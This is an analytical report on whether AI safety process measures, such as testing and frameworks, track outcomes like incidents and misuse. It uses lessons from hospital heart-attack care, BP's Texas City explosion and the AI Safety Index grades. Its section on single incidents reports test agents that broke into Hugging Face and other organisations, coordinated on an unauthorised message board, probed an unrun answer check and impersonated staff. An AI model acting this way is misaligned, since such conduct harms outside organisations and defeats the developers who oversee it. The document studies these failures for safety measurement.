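Aviation deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, according to the AI Incident Database. AI has no accepted equivalent of the passenger mile. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers not to treat incident counts as safety rates "without a defensible exposure denominator", meaning a measure of how much people used the systems.

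The change in the rate is the growth in incidents divided by the growth in use:

change in rate = (362 / 233) / growth in use = 1.55 / growth in use

Incidents per unit of use therefore rose if use grew by less than 55% between 2024 and 2025, and fell if it grew by more. The table shows the result for three invented series.

| Measure of use | Assumed growth, 2024 to 2025 | Change in incidents per unit of use |
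|---|---|---|
| Organisations using AI | 15% | +35% |
| People using chatbots | 100% | −22% |
| Text that models process | 900% | −84% |

All three growth rates could be true in the same year. The number of organisations using AI grows slowly once most have adopted it, while the amount of text can grow quickly because each user does more and agents work for hours on a single request. An analyst who chose the denominator after seeing the results could report either a large increase or a large decrease.

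The published comparisons disagree in a similar way. OECD's *AI incidents analysis and trends* divides incidents by all AI-related news events and finds a stable rate, while the monitor's page now describes a falling one. But the number of news events reflects press interest more than use. If journalists wrote twice as much about AI companies' share prices, the rate would fall even if incidents and use stayed the same.

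A survey reported by Stanford HAI has a better denominator, because business leaders answered for their own organisations. In both 2024 and 2025, 8% reported an AI incident. Among the organisations with incidents, the share with three to five rose from 30% to 50%, while the share with one or two fell from 42% to 29%. Stanford HAI interprets this as an increase in incidents, which may be right. But the share outside these two ranges also fell, from 28% to 21%, and if those organisations had many incidents each, the average could have stayed the same or dropped.

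The denominator of an incident rate should match the harm. Miles driven would suit robotaxis, conversations would suit chatbots, and hours of unsupervised work might suit agents. Even then, the rate can change because the users change. Suppose a chatbot has ten million users, 1,000 of whom want to misuse it, and ten million harmless users then join. Misuse per user halves, although the safeguards are the same and the 1,000 do as much damage as before.

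Total harm usually matters more to the public than harm per conversation, but the rate is more useful for judging whether a developer has become careless. Ideally, the rate would be measured among people who are trying to misuse the model, though even the developer would have to guess how many attackers it never noticed.

### What developers publish about misuse

Developers can see far more misuse than journalists can. The Future of Life Institute credits OpenAI with regularly reporting malicious uses it has disrupted. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that groups linked to the Iranian military, Russia and Yemen's Houthis had used Claude for military work, espionage or propaganda, according to news summaries in the OECD's monitor. Anthropic also said it had blocked attempts to develop biological weapons.

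These disclosures are good evidence that such misuse happens but poor evidence of how often, because the developer decides which cases to publish. A developer that publishes ten cases may have more misuse than one that publishes none, or it may only be looking harder and publishing more of what it finds. Counting the ten cases against it would give every developer a reason to publish fewer.

Another problem with counting banned accounts is that one person can open many. In one case on Atherton's list, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using fraudulent accounts and proxy services to copy Claude's abilities on a large scale. Banning a network like that could add thousands of accounts to the year's total while stopping only a few operators, who might return the next day.

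Detection also doesn't guarantee a response. Atherton lists an allegation that OpenAI failed to alert Canadian police about violent chats that ChatGPT had flagged before a school shooting in British Columbia in February 2026. In Argentina that September, an FBI alert led police to a 15-year-old who had used ChatGPT to plan a school attack, and nobody was hurt. A count of detected cases would not distinguish between the two. The Future of Life Institute has added a process indicator for how companies respond to major incidents, which might separate such cases.

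More detected misuse can mean more misuse or better detection. Suppose a developer finds 100 cases in one year and 150 in the next. If it catches a tenth of all cases in both years, misuse rose from 1,000 cases to 1,500. If its detectors improved from catching a tenth of cases to catching a fifth, misuse fell from 1,000 to 750.

The simplest check is to run this year's detector on a sample of last year's conversations, if the developer has kept them. Another uses two detectors that work independently, such as an automatic filter and a team that follows tips from outside. Ecologists count fish in a lake by a similar method. If the first detector finds 60 cases, the second finds 50, and 30 cases appear on both lists, then the first caught 30 of the second's 50, or 60%. Its 60 cases are therefore about 60% of the total, which comes to 100:

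estimated total = (first × second) / both = (60 × 50) / 30 = 100

Suppose that a year later the detectors find 80 and 75 cases, with 60 on both lists. The estimated total is still 100, but the number of different cases found has risen from 80 to 95, only because detection improved. The estimate will be too low if both detectors tend to miss the same cases, which seems likely when attackers are skilled.

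A developer could also estimate the rate of harmful output from a random sample of conversations. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI published a forecast based on ChatGPT conversations, but a forecast doesn't measure what happened after release. To distinguish a rate of 0.10% in one period from 0.12% in another, a developer would need about 430,000 conversations from each (for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level). A program would have to grade most of them. If it wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in a thousand, about half of its flags would be false at these rates.

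### From a single incident to its cause

Investigators can trace some incidents to a specific decision, and those incidents are more informative than the totals. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok produced antisemitic messages and praise for Hitler. Stanford HAI notes that this happened shortly after an update relaxed Grok's safety filters. The case is fairly strong evidence that a developer lowered a safeguard and that harmful output followed, but it isn't evidence that competition was the reason, since xAI may simply have wanted a more provocative chatbot.

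Several incidents in 2026 happened before the models involved were released or during testing. The largest began in July as a test of hacking skills at OpenAI. Agents working on the test broke into Hugging Face. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on a board that OpenAI hadn't authorised. About 700 of them joined the attack.

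OpenAI didn't discover the intrusion while it was happening. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, according to its technical report. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI had monitors that read agents' written reasoning, but they weren't running during the test. If they had been, they would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the breach, according to MINT's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), a digest of research and news.

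Greenblatt, Cotra and Wijk spent six days at OpenAI and analysed roughly 1,300 transcripts for METR's report. They found that the agents had been gathering information about a check on their answers that OpenAI never ran. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and this difficulty may have given the agents more reason to look for another way to score.

Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that three of its models had breached three outside organisations during tests since April, Anadolu Agency reported. Anthropic blamed errors in how the tests were set up. MINT's *Agents and AI Security* (2026) reports that in one test Claude was told it had no internet access but was connected to the live internet, and that the fictional target had the same name as a real website. An independent review by METR was planned.

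The models may have believed that their targets were fictional, so how much they were at fault is disputed. Tim Hua argued on the forum LessWrong that all three models had rationalised what they did. He urged Anthropic to test earlier versions of the models and examine their internal states before deciding what they had believed. Anthropic later said it was unresolved whether the models had knowingly disregarded evidence about their surroundings. If they had, correcting the test's instructions wouldn't be enough to prevent a repeat.

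The problem also extends beyond developers. In late October, agents run by Trajectory Labs, a company that tests AI safety, tried to exploit the website of the research organisation Epoch AI and impersonated its staff. There were three events, and the first took place without Epoch's approval or any notice from Trajectory. Trajectory said the agents were publicly available frontier models. Epoch hasn't named the models because it hasn't verified which ones were involved.

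The investigations of the OpenAI and Anthropic cases found specific process failures, namely monitors that nobody had switched on and tests with false instructions. Outsiders would have struggled to find either in a system card. Incidents can reveal weaknesses in a developer's safety work that its documents leave out, but only after someone has suffered the consequences.

These incidents don't show that developers have become less careful than they were a year earlier. Older models may have had equally poor supervision but lacked the skill to break into anything. The incidents also arose from testing, so a developer that never tested its models' hacking skills couldn't have had one, and more testing with the same care would produce more of them. A fair comparison over time would count breakouts per thousand hours of testing, for models of similar ability.

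### When serious incidents are rare

Incidents as serious as the Hugging Face intrusion are still few. Suppose that they happen independently of each other and average two a year. The probability of exactly k in a year is then

P(k) = e⁻² × 2ᵏ / k!

The Poisson distribution is the standard model for counts of rare events. To check whether the average has doubled, an observer could raise an alarm whenever a year's count reaches some threshold.

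| Alarm at | Chance of a false alarm in a year | Chance of catching a doubling in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Four or more | 14% | 57% |
| Five or more | 5% | 37% |
| Six or more | 2% | 21% |

With the threshold at five, the observer would raise a false alarm in about one year in twenty. If the average doubled to four, the alarm would go off in only 37% of years, taking 2.7 years on average. Lowering the threshold to four would catch more doublings but raise a false alarm every seven years. Counting over five years at a time works better, since a threshold of sixteen incidents has about the same 5% chance of a false alarm and catches a doubling 84% of the time. However, developers would have replaced their models many times during those five years.

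Counting milder events can help, as Hopkins advised for chemical plants. If a normal year averages 200 minor incidents, an alarm set at 224 would also go off falsely in about 5% of normal years. It would catch a 10% rise about 40% of the time and a doubling almost every time. But the minor events must share causes with the severe ones, so a rise in deepfake scams would not indicate how often agents escape from tests.

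For agents, a suitable event might be an attempt to leave the test environment that was blocked by a safeguard. The AI Incident Database normally excludes events that a built-in safeguard contained, so developers would have to supply the figures. They would also need to separate changes in the number of attempts from changes in detection, because a developer's count would jump when it first switched on its monitors, even if attempts had not increased.

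Real incidents aren't fully independent. One badly designed test can produce several breaches, as may have happened at Anthropic. Such clusters make false alarms more common than the table shows, so an observer should count separate causes as well as incidents.

A record with no incidents is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If each trial has the same probability p of an incident and the trials are independent, the chance of no incidents in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit for p of about 3/n, known as the rule of three. A developer that runs 300 tests without a breakout can therefore be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 1%. If it then gives the same agents 100,000 similar tasks, up to about 1,000 breakouts would be consistent with its tests.

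The upper limit from this rule also depends heavily on whether the trials are independent. If 1,200 agents worked separately and none broke out, the upper limit would be 0.25% per agent. But if the agents can exchange messages and act together, as OpenAI's did, the whole group may count as a single trial, and one trial without an incident only puts the upper limit at 95%.

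## How well process measures have tracked outcomes in medicine and hazardous industry

Hospitals and refineries have collected process and outcome measures for decades, so researchers can check whether organisations that follow good practice also get good results. Too few companies build advanced AI models for researchers to run the same check in AI.

### Heart attack care in American hospitals

In the early 2000s Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, began measuring how often hospitals gave certain recommended treatments. Two studies from 2006 compared these process measures with death rates.

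Bradley and colleagues (2006), in *Hospital quality for acute myocardial infarction*, compared process measures with death rates at 962 hospitals in a national register of heart attacks, using data from 2002 and 2003. The measures covered the use of aspirin and beta blockers (drugs that slow the heart) on arrival and at discharge, the use of ACE inhibitors (which lower blood pressure), advice on giving up smoking, and the time taken to restore blood flow to the heart. The outcome was the 30-day death rate among patients aged 66 or over, adjusted for how ill they were. Hospitals that did well on one drug measure tended to do well on the others, with correlations of at least 0.40. But all the measures together explained only 6.0% of the variation in death rates between hospitals.

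*Relationship between Medicare's hospital compare performance measures and mortality rates* (Werner and Bradlow, 2006) compared death rates among 3,657 hospitals in 2004, using ten process measures for heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia. For heart attacks, hospitals at the 75th percentile of performance had a 30-day death rate 0.6 percentage points lower than hospitals at the 25th, and a one-year rate 1.2 points lower. The gaps were 0.1 to 0.2 points for heart failure and 0.1 to 0.5 for pneumonia. A gap of 0.6 points is six deaths per 1,000 patients, which is important nationally, though too small to give an individual patient much reason to travel to a different hospital.

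Clinical trials had estimated how many deaths the measured treatments prevent. *Hospital Performance Measures and Quality of Care* (Werner, Bradlow and Asch, 2008) compared those estimates with the differences in one-year death rates between high-scoring and low-scoring hospitals. For most of the heart attack measures, the actual difference was three times as large as the trials predicted. Hospitals that reliably gave aspirin were probably also better at other things that weren't measured. If so, a hospital that improved its aspirin score and changed nothing else would reduce deaths by only about a third as much as the comparison between hospitals suggests.

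### Why the association was weak

One explanation is that Medicare chose the wrong measures. The pneumonia measures included whether staff had measured blood oxygen and asked about vaccination, and neither step treats the disease. Werner favoured a version of this explanation. She told reporters that other things make outcomes differ between hospitals and that "we are not capturing those differences using these measures", according to California Healthline's *Hospital Mortality Rates Differ Little Despite Rankings*.

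Another is that most hospitals already gave the treatments to most patients. Suppose that a drug cuts the risk of death from 15% to 12%, and that the share of patients who receive it has a standard deviation of 7 percentage points across hospitals. A hospital one standard deviation above the average would then have a death rate only 0.2 points lower (7% of 3 points). If death rates have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the drug explains about 2% of their variation:

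share explained = (0.21 / 1.5)² ≈ 0.02

The drug saves three lives for every 100 patients who take it, but how often hospitals give it hardly predicts which hospitals have the fewest deaths. If every hospital gave it to every patient, its use would explain none of the difference in deaths between hospitals.

Differences between patients may also distort the comparison. Werner and Bradlow adjusted for risk with administrative data, which may under-report patients' other illnesses, according to a brief by VA HSR&D, the research service of the US veterans' health system. Under-reporting would make good practice look less useful than it is if the best hospitals attract the sickest patients, and more useful if they serve healthier neighbourhoods. The second possibility could account for part of the threefold gap.

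Death rates are also noisy. In a hospital with 100 heart attack patients and a true risk of 15%, chance alone gives the yearly death rate a standard deviation of about 3.6 points. If real differences between hospitals have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, they make up only 15% of the recorded variation. Process measures that explained 40% of the real differences would then explain just 6% of the recorded ones, the same share that Bradley and colleagues found. (These numbers are only illustrative.)

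Heart attacks are one of the better cases for judging hospitals by outcomes. *Does Hospital Competition Save Lives?*, a study of English hospitals, used heart attack deaths to measure quality partly because they are common and hard for hospitals to manipulate. In 2008, 11.7% of emergency heart attack patients died within 30 days, compared with 0.20% of patients after a planned hip replacement. At that rate, a hospital that replaced 500 hips a year would average one death a year. A hospital's rank can also depend on how deaths are counted. *Comparing hospital mortality* ranked hospitals by three versions of the 30-day death rate. For heart attacks, the correlations between the rankings were all above 0.8, but for hip fractures one was 0.49.

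Noise can explain why the measures accounted for so little variation, but not why the average gaps were so small, because random errors in death rates would mostly cancel out across 3,657 hospitals. The small gaps fit better with treatments that have modest effects and that most patients already receive. This is more favourable to process measures than the 6% suggests, because it doesn't imply that hospitals could stop giving aspirin without harm.

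### Later evidence and a successful change

Other studies have given mixed results. *What is the empirical evidence that hospitals with higher-risk adjusted mortality rates provide poorer quality care?*, a systematic review of 36 studies, found that the same approach could produce conflicting results. One investigator who checked case notes found lower mortality where hospitals followed recommended practice more closely, while another who did the same found no such relationship.

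*Performance of hospitals according to the ESC ACCA quality indicators*, a later study of a British heart attack register, found a much stronger association. Patients who received most of the recommended care had about 95% lower odds of dying within 30 days than those who received none. The treatments alone are unlikely to explain such a large difference. Being close to death can also reduce the care a patient receives, since some very ill patients can't safely take the drugs and those who die within hours have little time to receive them. American researchers who compared whole hospitals were less exposed to this problem, but the care they compared varied much less.

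Before-and-after comparisons can give clearer evidence. In 2004, intensive care units in Michigan began a programme, led by the physician Peter Pronovost, to prevent infections from catheters in large veins. Staff followed a short checklist that included washing their hands, disinfecting the patient's skin and removing catheters that were no longer needed. Within 18 months the average infection rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 days of catheter use. The programme had no comparison group, so some of the fall might have happened anyway. But the checklist steps guarded directly against the infections that staff counted, which were frequent enough for a change to show.

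### Texas City and the wrong outcome

On 23 March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. The refinery's recordable injury rate had been a third of the industry average, and had improved so much in 2004 that BP paid the entire workforce extra. Three people died there that year, but the official injury rate excludes deaths, as Hopkins points out. The refinery had 23 deaths in the 30 years before the explosion, according to ICIS's *BP Texas City explosion may lead to major changes in process safety* (2007).

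Most refinery injuries come from falls, vehicle crashes and similar accidents, which engineers classify under personal safety. Explosions come under process safety, which concerns leaks, corrosion, faulty alarms and other failures of the plant. ("Process" here means the chemical process, and process safety has both process and outcome indicators.) If a refinery made its staff wear harnesses and drive slowly but let its pipes corrode, its injury rate would fall while the danger of an explosion rose.

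The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel, concluded that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for evidence of acceptable process safety. British inspectors had warned BP about this after three incidents at its Grangemouth complex in Scotland in 2000, criticising the company for judging the danger of major accidents by how often workers lost time to injury. BP acknowledged that such figures could give "a false sense of security".

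BP also had better data. The table shows some of the figures that it reported to the Baker Panel for Texas City.

| Texas City refinery | 2002 | 2003 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks and other losses of containment | 399 | 493 | 607 |
| Overdue inspections of pressure safety valves | 1,191 | 565 | 263 |
| Overdue inspections of pressure vessels | – | 548 | 696 |
| Overdue inspections of storage tanks | 58 | 9 | 342 |

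Leaks, an outcome indicator, rose by 52% in two years. If leaks are independent events, that increase is more than six times what chance would typically produce, although better reporting could explain some of it. The process indicators were mixed. A manager who watched only the safety-valve backlog would have seen it fall by more than three-quarters, while the backlogs for vessels and tanks grew in the last year.

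In 2003 BP's safety group told a board committee that it would monitor leaks and overdue inspections, but the group's report the next year mentioned neither. Managers' performance contracts didn't include either measure, and BP combined much of the data from different refineries before senior executives saw it, which made local trends harder to notice. Hopkins adds that half of most workers' bonus depended on cost-cutting and only 10% on safety, which BP measured by injuries.

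The regulator had similar priorities. The US workplace safety agency concentrated on sites with high injury rates and carried out only one planned process-safety inspection at Texas City, in 1998, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*. The refinery's low injury rate therefore made inspections less likely.

The US Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) also found that BP had tracked and rewarded the wrong outcome, but it was equally critical of the refinery's paperwork. Staff had marked a safety analysis for the trailers near the unit that exploded as complete, though nobody had done a significant hazard analysis. They had also marked critical steps in the start-up procedure as complete without doing them. An assessor who counted completed forms would have thought the refinery was managing its risks.

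Data from BP's other refineries had similar faults. Cherry Point, in Washington State, reported no overdue inspections for 2002, but a BP audit that year found 207 safety valves, tanks and vessels overdue for inspection. The refinery may have cleared the backlog by the end of the year, but the Baker Panel's consultants later found problems with how it scheduled and tracked inspections, and the panel doubted the refinery's figures. At the Whiting refinery in Indiana, the backlog for pipes at the end of 2005 was either 250 or 51,870, depending on whether one counted piping systems or the points where inspectors measure pipe thickness. Carson counted systems and Toledo counted points, so their backlogs were not directly comparable.

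### Hopkins's objection to the Baker Panel

The Baker Panel blamed BP's reliance on lagging indicators for its failure to notice the decline. Hopkins thought this was wrong. Injury rates misled BP because they measured personal safety, and a leading indicator of personal safety, such as attendance at a ladder safety course, would have misled it too. The panel's own main recommendation was a lagging indicator that combined fires, explosions, leaks and process-related injuries. Texas City had hundreds of leaks a year, enough for managers to see whether safety was improving without waiting for a disaster.

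Hopkins prefers to count failures in use where possible, because each one brings the plant closer to an accident. His broader example is Chinese coal mines, where he put deaths at well over 10,000 a year. He argued that if the mines carried out more safety audits and just as many miners died, nobody should conclude that safety management had improved. That would be sound if mining conditions stayed the same, but if the mines had also moved into deeper, more dangerous seams, the audits might have prevented a rise in deaths.

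Hopkins distinguishes performance indicators from warnings. Before an explosion at a gas plant in Longford, Australia, an unusually cold temperature should have alerted the operators. Such a warning may occur only once and cannot be used to calculate a rate, but the company still needs to investigate it. The plant also had an excellent injury record.

Indicators that work well for one hazard may also miss another in the same industry. After the 2010 blowout at BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico, Hopkins noted in *Safety Indicators for Offshore Drilling* that work on process-safety indicators since Texas City hadn't focused on blowouts.

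### The four tiers of Recommended Practice 754

After Texas City, CSB recommended that the industry develop common indicators. The American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's trade association, formed a committee that at first included the United Steelworkers union. According to CSB, the union left in August 2009 because it considered the committee's membership unbalanced, and API issued its standard, *Recommended Practice 754*, the following April. The standard, now in its third edition, sorts indicators into four tiers. The last column of the table gives rough AI counterparts.

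| Tier | What companies count | Who sees it | Possible AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Leaks and other releases with greater consequences | Public | Agents break into an outside company |
| 2 | Releases with lesser consequences | Public | A model helps with a small fraud |
| 3 | Challenges to safety systems, such as operation outside safe limits | The company | A safeguard blocks an agent's attempt to leave a test |
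| 4 | Operating discipline and the management system | The company | The developer finishes planned tests before release |

The lower tiers are more "leading", but the standard doesn't depend on a sharp division between leading and lagging indicators. Tier 3 includes smaller leaks, equipment that fails an inspection, and times when a safety device had to activate. Like alarms that fail a test, these events can reveal a weakness before a major release.

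API standardised the definitions for Tiers 1 and 2 and left companies to define their own indicators for Tiers 3 and 4, as Keim explained in a presentation to CSB. This makes the published figures more comparable and lets each plant track the equipment it has. But outsiders learn about a decline in operating discipline only after it has caused a release. Even the upper tiers need careful definitions. The Baker Panel's proposed count of process incidents, for example, counted a short-circuited switch as a fire but excluded a fire in an office rubbish bin.

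Public information about AI follows almost the reverse pattern. Developers publish system cards, which contain much that would belong in Tier 4, while serious incidents have no common definition and reach the public through journalists or the developer's own announcements. However, anyone with access to a model can try to jailbreak it, whereas a refinery's neighbours can't test its safety valves.

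### What carries over to AI

The lesson of Texas City applies most directly to AI. Like minor injuries, unsafe answers in chat are frequent and easy to count, but they may have different causes from rarer dangers, such as agents escaping from a test. OpenAI's published rates of unsafe answers did not indicate that its agents would break into Hugging Face. Outcome indicators can therefore help detect a race only if they cover the hazards on which developers might cut corners.

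The finding by Werner and colleagues that process measures partly reflect unmeasured quality may also apply to AI. A developer that tests the final version of its model and dates each test in its system card is probably careful in other ways. But Medicare was paying hospitals at the time to report their data, whatever their scores. If AI developers were rewarded for high scores, these practices would be weaker evidence of care, because careless developers would imitate them.

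Process indicators for AI may explain more or less of the variation in outcomes than the 6% found in the hospital studies. Hospitals differed little in their use of aspirin, whereas some AI developers test extensively before release and others publish no risk tests. These larger differences in practice could produce larger differences in outcome. But trials had shown that aspirin works before anyone counted how often hospitals gave it. AI developers have no comparable evidence that eight weeks of testing prevents more harm than four, or that a certain number of safety staff is enough.

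There are also too few AI developers to detect a relationship as weak as the one in hospitals. An R² of 6% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.24, and an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level would require roughly 130 developers. With six developers, a correlation would have to exceed 0.81 to be significant. Including several models from each developer would help less than it seems, because models from the same developer share staff, methods and safeguards.

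Comparisons over time are also harder for AI. Hospitals treat heart attacks with aspirin year after year, and the condition doesn't adapt to the drug. The Texas City refinery was still largely the same in 2004 as in 2002, so a rise in leaks was a fairly clear sign of trouble. A rise in AI misuse is harder to interpret because a developer may replace its leading model several times in two years, while attackers learn new methods and users give the models new kinds of work.

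AI developers can, however, run experiments that hospitals can't. A developer can make two copies of a model, add a safeguard to one, and run the same thousand attacks on both, whereas a doctor can't treat the same patient both with and without aspirin. The comparison would give good evidence of how the safeguard affects test outcomes, at least for those attacks. The effect of testing time on safety is harder to study, because it depends on what testers find and what the company then fixes. A developer could have two teams test the same model, one for two weeks and the other for eight, and compare the weaknesses they report. It would need many pairs of teams, because one skilled tester could make the shorter search look better.

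## Cases in which the two kinds disagree, and how to find out why

When process and outcome indicators disagree, an observer can reasonably trust the outcome indicators, trust the process indicators, or draw no conclusion from either alone.

### Three positions

Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, relies on outcome indicators. He responds to an audience member's concern that competition to release better models might lead companies to skimp on testing. Rinehart agrees that there is a race but thinks it is making models more aligned, because the pressure to release also gives developers strong reasons to build better alignment tools. His evidence is that misalignment scores on Petri, Anthropic's automated test for misbehaviour, fell sharply over 2025 while capabilities rose. He credits Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with progress, but not xAI.

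Rinehart bases his reasoning on the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who thought that society has to search for safety because nobody knows in advance which precautions will work. On this view, developers learn by building models, attacking them and correcting the failures, and each correction makes the next one easier. An outsider who counts weeks of testing therefore assumes that somebody already knows how much testing is useful. A developer that drops a procedure may have learned that it never caught a problem.

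Rinehart's evidence that competition caused the improvement is thin. xAI competes in the same market as the other three companies, so competition should have improved its models too. Something else, such as managers' priorities, must explain at least part of the difference. The scores may also overstate the progress. He quotes Jan Leike, who now leads alignment work at Anthropic, as saying that "for the first time we have an alignment metric to hill-climb on". Hill-climbing means adjusting a model repeatedly to improve its score. This is useful to engineers, but it makes the score a target, and a measure tends to become less reliable once it is a target (Goodhart's law).

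Rinehart's argument also depends on developers continuing to search for failures. If competition led them to do less red-teaming, they would find fewer failures to correct, even while published results looked good. He concedes that the trend may not continue in much more capable models.

People who trust process indicators point to the delay between a cut in safety work and the harm it causes. Suppose a developer promises to stop development if its model reaches a danger threshold, then withdraws the promise. No test score or incident count will change until a model reaches the threshold, which may be too late. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the Future of Life Institute's review panel, used process evidence in July 2026 when he acknowledged that the industry was doing some good safety work but said that companies had "backed away from earlier commitments" to match their safety measures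 to their models' capabilities.

This position tends to produce false alarms. A developer with better tools will do less of some kinds of work. In the hospital studies, even well-chosen process measures explained little of the difference in death rates.

The third position is that neither kind of indicator means much without the other. In the earlier worked example, an observer needed both the jailbreak score and the effort to estimate what users had lost. But someone with twenty indicators can nearly always find one that supports what they already believed. Observers can limit this problem by writing down, before they see the figures, which results would change their minds.

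### A real case of each combination

| | Outcome better | Outcome worse |
|---|---|---|
| **Process better** | Several developers added layers of defence against biological misuse, and the time an expert needed for a universal jailbreak rose from 10 minutes to over seven hours | Leading developers published fuller safety frameworks, and agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations in 2026 |
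| **Process worse** | OpenAI reportedly cut its testing time, and its later models resisted prompt injection much better | xAI relaxed Grok's filters in July 2025, and the chatbot then posted antisemitic messages |

The cases in the first column are less certain. The two systems that the UK institute compared may come from different developers, and OpenAI's shorter testing and better scores concern different models.

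The safety frameworks and the agent incidents are easier to reconcile. A framework sets out how a company will identify and manage severe risks. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that companies still paid too little attention to the risks of using their models internally before release. The agents broke out during tests, so a company could have improved its rules for releasing models without doing anything to prevent these incidents.

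Grok is the clearest case of process and outcome worsening together. A process indicator would have given a warning only if xAI had announced the relaxed filters in advance or outsiders had tested the new version immediately.

A later Grok case shows that an announced safeguard may be only a partial improvement in process. In January 2026 Grok produced about 6,700 sexualised images an hour over one 24-hour period, according to press reports collected by the Future of Life Institute. Researchers estimated that it produced about three million in less than two weeks, including around 23,000 of children. xAI initially blamed its users. On 15 January it announced technical limits on editing pictures of real people, but journalists found that the separate Grok app could still make such images and that people could then post them on X.

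### Both kinds in the AI Safety Index

The AI Safety Index covers both kinds of indicator. A panel of outside experts grades each company from A to F in six domains. The Current Harms domain is meant to cover outcomes, and the other five mainly cover what companies do, plan or disclose. The table combines the July 2025 and July 2026 editions with the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), published in December 2025. Each cell gives the three grades in chronological order.

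| Company | Current Harms | Risk Assessment | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance | Information Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B−, C+, B− | C+, B, C+ | C, C+, B− | D, D, D+ | A−, B−, B | A−, A−, B+ |
| OpenAI | B, C−, C | C, B, C+ | C, C+, C+ | F, D, D+ | C−, C+, C | B, B, B− |
| Google DeepMind | C+, C, C | C−, C+, C+ | D+, C+, C | D−, D, D | D, C−, C− | B, C, B− |
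| Meta | D+, D+, D− | D, D, D+ | D+, D+, C− | F, F, F | D−, D, D+ | D, D−, D+ |
| xAI | D+, F, F | F, D, D− | D+, D+, D | F, F, F | C−, D, F | C+, C, D |
| Z.ai | D, D, C− | F, D+, F | F, D−, D− | F, F, F | D+, D, F | D, C−, D |
| DeepSeek | D, D+, D− | F, D, F | F, F, F | F, F, F | D+, D, F | F, C−, D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | –, D+, C− | –, D, F | –, F, D− | –, F, F | –, D+, D− | –, D+, D |
| Mistral | –, –, F | –, –, F | –, –, F | –, –, F | –, –, F | –, –, D− |

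The index converts letter grades to numbers on its own scale, where a B is 3.0, a C is 2.0 and an F is zero. Averaging the five process domains gives a rough process score to compare with Current Harms. Neighbouring grades usually differ by 0.3 or 0.4 points, so changes of 0.1 or 0.2 in the average mean little.

| Company | Outcome, from July 2025 to July 2026 | Process, same period | Outcome, from December 2025 to July 2026 | Process, same period |
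|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.0 | 0.0 | +0.4 | 0.0 |
| OpenAI | −1.0 | +0.4 | +0.3 | −0.2 |
| Google DeepMind | −0.3 | +0.4 | 0.0 | +0.1 |
| Meta | −0.6 | +0.3 | −0.6 | +0.3 |
| xAI | −1.3 | −0.5 | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| Z.ai | +0.7 | −0.1 | +0.7 | −0.6 |
| DeepSeek | −0.3 | −0.1 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | +0.4 | −0.2 |

Over the full year, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta improved on process and got worse on outcomes, the opposite of what one would expect from Rinehart's argument. But the result depends on the starting point. If we measure from December instead, OpenAI's outcome grade rose and its process average fell slightly.

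In July 2026, companies with good process grades also tended to have good outcome grades, with a correlation of about 0.74 across the nine companies. Reviewers who think well of a company may mark it up in every domain, which would inflate this figure. However, scores on the HELM Safety benchmark, which don't depend on the reviewers, also correlated with the process average, at about 0.63 across the eight companies that had them.

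However, for the seven companies in both the July 2025 and July 2026 editions, changes in the process grade between editions were almost uncorrelated with changes in the outcome grade. Seven companies are too few to rule out a relationship. But detecting a race requires detecting changes, and the index gives little reason to think that a change in one kind of grade can substitute for a change in the other.

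### What moved the outcome grade

Some of the changes in Current Harms come from changes to the index's indicators. Only six Current Harms indicators appear in all three editions. After July 2025 the Future of Life Institute dropped two tests of resistance to attack and added a set of benchmarks from the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. In July 2026 it added two indicators, one for major safety incidents and one for military use. The process domains changed too, and Information Sharing went from six indicators to ten between July and December 2025.

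Several Current Harms indicators measure a company's choices rather than outcomes, including those on watermarks, privacy settings, military contracts and protection against tampering with safeguards. The new incident indicator covers both the harm and the company's response. Only the four sets of benchmark results clearly measure outcomes. In July 2025 reviewers praised Anthropic as the only company that didn't train on users' conversations by default. Anthropic changed that policy in August, and its Current Harms grade fell from B− to C+ in the next edition. The policy change may explain some of the fall, but it isn't evidence that Anthropic's models had become more harmful.

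Reviewers also decide how much weight each indicator deserves. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) attributes much of the drop in Current Harms scores in December 2025 to incidents involving ChatGPT. The index didn't add an indicator for incidents until the following July, so that addition can't explain OpenAI's fall from B to C−. OpenAI's grade rose to C in the edition that added the indicator. The incidents, which included suicides, belong in any measure of outcomes, but reviewers had based OpenAI's earlier B mostly on other evidence.

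Meta's grade fell to D− although the July 2026 edition had no benchmark results for its leading model. Reviewers mentioned a jury finding that cost the company $375 million. That case was about children's safety on Meta's platforms, and Meta had asked the court to keep AI chatbots out of the trial.

The grades for Google DeepMind and xAI also differ more than their test results. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3 have the same published averages on three of the four sets of benchmarks, and Grok did better on the fourth. Google DeepMind still received a C and xAI an F, probably because of Grok's sexualised images. The averages need careful reading, because Gemini's 0.87 on HELM Safety leaves out the test of social bias, on which it scored zero. That score is worse than guessing and probably reflects a formatting fault. Including it would lower the average to 0.70.

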